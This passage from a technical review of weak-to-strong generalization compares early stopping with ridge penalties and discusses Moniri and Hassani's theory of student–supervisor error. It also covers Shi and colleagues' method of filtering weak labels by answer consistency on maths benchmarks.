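Early stopping and weight decay do similar things in simple models, so it may seem odd that early stopping could help while weight decay did not. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová describe stopping as an implicit form of regularization. A simple example is a linear student that starts from zero, has plenty of weak labels and uses features that vary independently. As in the earlier two-pattern calculation, by time *t* it has learned a share 1 − e^(−*vt*) of the supervisor's coefficient on each feature, where *v* is the feature's variance. *Ridge regression* instead trains to the end but adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients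 to the loss, so the student keeps a share *v*/(*v* + λ).

| Variance of the feature | Share learned by stopping at *t* = 1 | Share kept with a ridge penalty of λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 91% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1% |

Both methods keep what the supervisor taught about prominent features and discard most of the rest. They help if the supervisor's mistakes depend mainly on minor features. If a mistake depends on a prominent feature, which word overlap might be, the student will copy it under either method.

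### What a ridge penalty can repair

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) works out exactly when a ridge penalty lets a student beat its supervisor. Both models are linear regressions on the same features, each with its own penalty. The supervisor learns from true answers with random noise added, and the student learns from the supervisor's predictions on fresh inputs.

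A proof for ridge regression shows that, whatever penalty the student uses, it can outperform its supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was below its best value. In that case, the supervisor has fitted some of the noise in its own training data, and a penalty on the student can remove part of that noise.

Their formulas give the following errors for 500 features, 2,000 training examples per model, noise with a variance of 1 and a true pattern with a total strength of 1. The errors exclude the noise that no model could predict.

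| Model | Ridge penalty | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0 | 0.333 |
| Student of that supervisor | 0 | 0.333 |
| Student of that supervisor | 0.25 | 0.263 |
| Student of that supervisor | 1 | 0.377 |
| Supervisor with its best penalty | 0.25 | 0.236 |

A ridge penalty of 0.25 on the student removes about a fifth of the supervisor's error, close to the most that any ridge penalty can remove here. The student is still less accurate than the supervisor would have been with a well-chosen penalty of its own. Too large a penalty does much the same harm as stopping too early, because both remove too much of the true signal along with the noise.

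Choosing the penalty raises the same problem as choosing a checkpoint. With no penalty, this student reproduces its supervisor exactly, so it agrees perfectly with held-out weak labels. A developer who chose the penalty by that agreement would always choose zero and get no improvement over the supervisor.

When the student has fewer weak labels than features, it cannot recover all of the supervisor's coefficients. Moniri and Hassani prove that it can then outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty is far enough below its best value and the student's own penalty falls within a limited range. They treat the lost information as harmful. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* disputes this because its student can gain by losing information about the features that vary least. The student cannot gain this way in Moniri and Hassani's ridge model, where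 all features vary equally.

An ordinary ridge penalty applies equally to every direction in the student's features. Moniri and Hassani also study a weighted penalty that is lighter in one direction, which represents something the student learned during pretraining. The student can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty, but only if that direction matches the true pattern closely enough.

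This suggests one reason why weight decay and dropout might fail where the confidence loss succeeds. The confidence loss favours the student's own answers, while weight decay and dropout do not favour what the student already knows about the task over its supervisor's mistakes. The confidence loss should therefore help when the student's answers are good and do harm when they are not. The comparison is only an analogy, since Moniri and Hassani do not analyse the confidence loss or fine-tune language models.

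Moniri and Hassani consider short training in a separate theoretical model, where a task requires two skills. Their example is conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires reasoning and vocabulary. The student already knows how to reason from pretraining, and the supervisor can teach it only the vocabulary. After one training step on the supervisor's labels, the student has learned some vocabulary and can still reason. They warn that too much training could make it forget how to reason, but their theorem covers only the first step, so it does not give a best stopping time.

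### Removing doubtful labels

Another approach is to remove wrong labels before the student can copy them. Shi and colleagues do this for mathematics problems in two stages:

1. The supervisor answers each question ten times, writing out its reasoning. If seven of the ten attempts reach the same final answer, its confidence is 70%. The student trains only on questions where confidence is above a chosen threshold.
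2. The trained student answers the questions that the first stage discarded. Its most consistent answers join the training set, and a fresh copy of the original student trains on the enlarged set.

The baseline student trains on the supervisor's answers to all the questions. The table gives accuracy, with PGR in brackets.

| Student and test | Baseline | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
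| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 75.2% (7%) | 80.3% (99%) | 81.5% (121%) |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 27.2% (36%) | 34.4% (113%) | 35.2% (121%) |
| Deepseek 67B, GSM8K | 62.4% (51%) | 71.1% (83%) | 72.9% (90%) |
| Deepseek 67B, MATH | 16.8% (66%) | 21.2% (120%) | 21.8% (127%) |

Most of the gain comes from the first stage. On the 500-question MATH test, the second stage adds only four correct answers for Llama 3 and three for Deepseek. Several students beat the model trained on true labels, so its score was not an upper limit on what students could do.

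The figures are probably somewhat too high, because they are the best results from several thresholds, chosen by accuracy on the test questions. True-label stopping has the same advantage. When Shi and colleagues tested the Deepseek students on 5,000 MATH questions instead of 500, the highest PGR fell from 127% to 111%. The improvement over the baseline is still much too large for luck alone to explain.

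Gains were smaller on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tasks. With Qwen-14B as the student and Qwen-1.8B as its supervisor, the two stages raised PGR from 50% to 61% on science questions, from 45% to 51% on recognising paraphrases and from 42% to 46% on judgements about justice. Shi and colleagues suggest the gains may have been smaller because these experiments measured confidence from the model's raw output scores instead of repeated answers.

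Filtering also removes difficult questions, because the supervisor answers them least consistently. As the threshold rose, the average difficulty of the remaining MATH questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and the share of counting and probability questions fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. With the strictest threshold, which kept only questions where all ten answers agreed, Llama 3 70B scored 22.6% on MATH, below its supervisor's 23.8%.

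The second stage recovers some of the difficult questions, but the student's answers need filtering too. In one GSM8K comparison, Llama 3 scored 80.1% after the first stage. Adding only the student's confident answers raised this to 81.5%, while adding all its answers lowered it to 78.8%.

The loss of difficult questions may help explain why a simpler filter did less well for Burns and colleagues, who kept only the 5–20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. The filter helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached about 70–80%. Better labels contain fewer mistakes to remove, but the student still loses most of its training data.

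Consistency is also an imperfect guide to correctness. A supervisor with a systematic misunderstanding may give the same wrong answer all ten times, and the filter will keep that label. Filtering can therefore leave fewer mistakes but a larger proportion of systematic ones, which the student can learn as a rule. Shi and colleagues trained every student for two epochs and did not compare filtering with early stopping, so their results do not show whether filtering makes stopping time less important.

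A developer who filters labels would still need to choose a threshold without true labels, and the best threshold varied between tasks. For the first stage, it was 70% in three of the four mathematics experiments but 30% for Deepseek on MATH. Using 70% there would have given 16.4% accuracy, slightly worse than the 16.8% without filtering.
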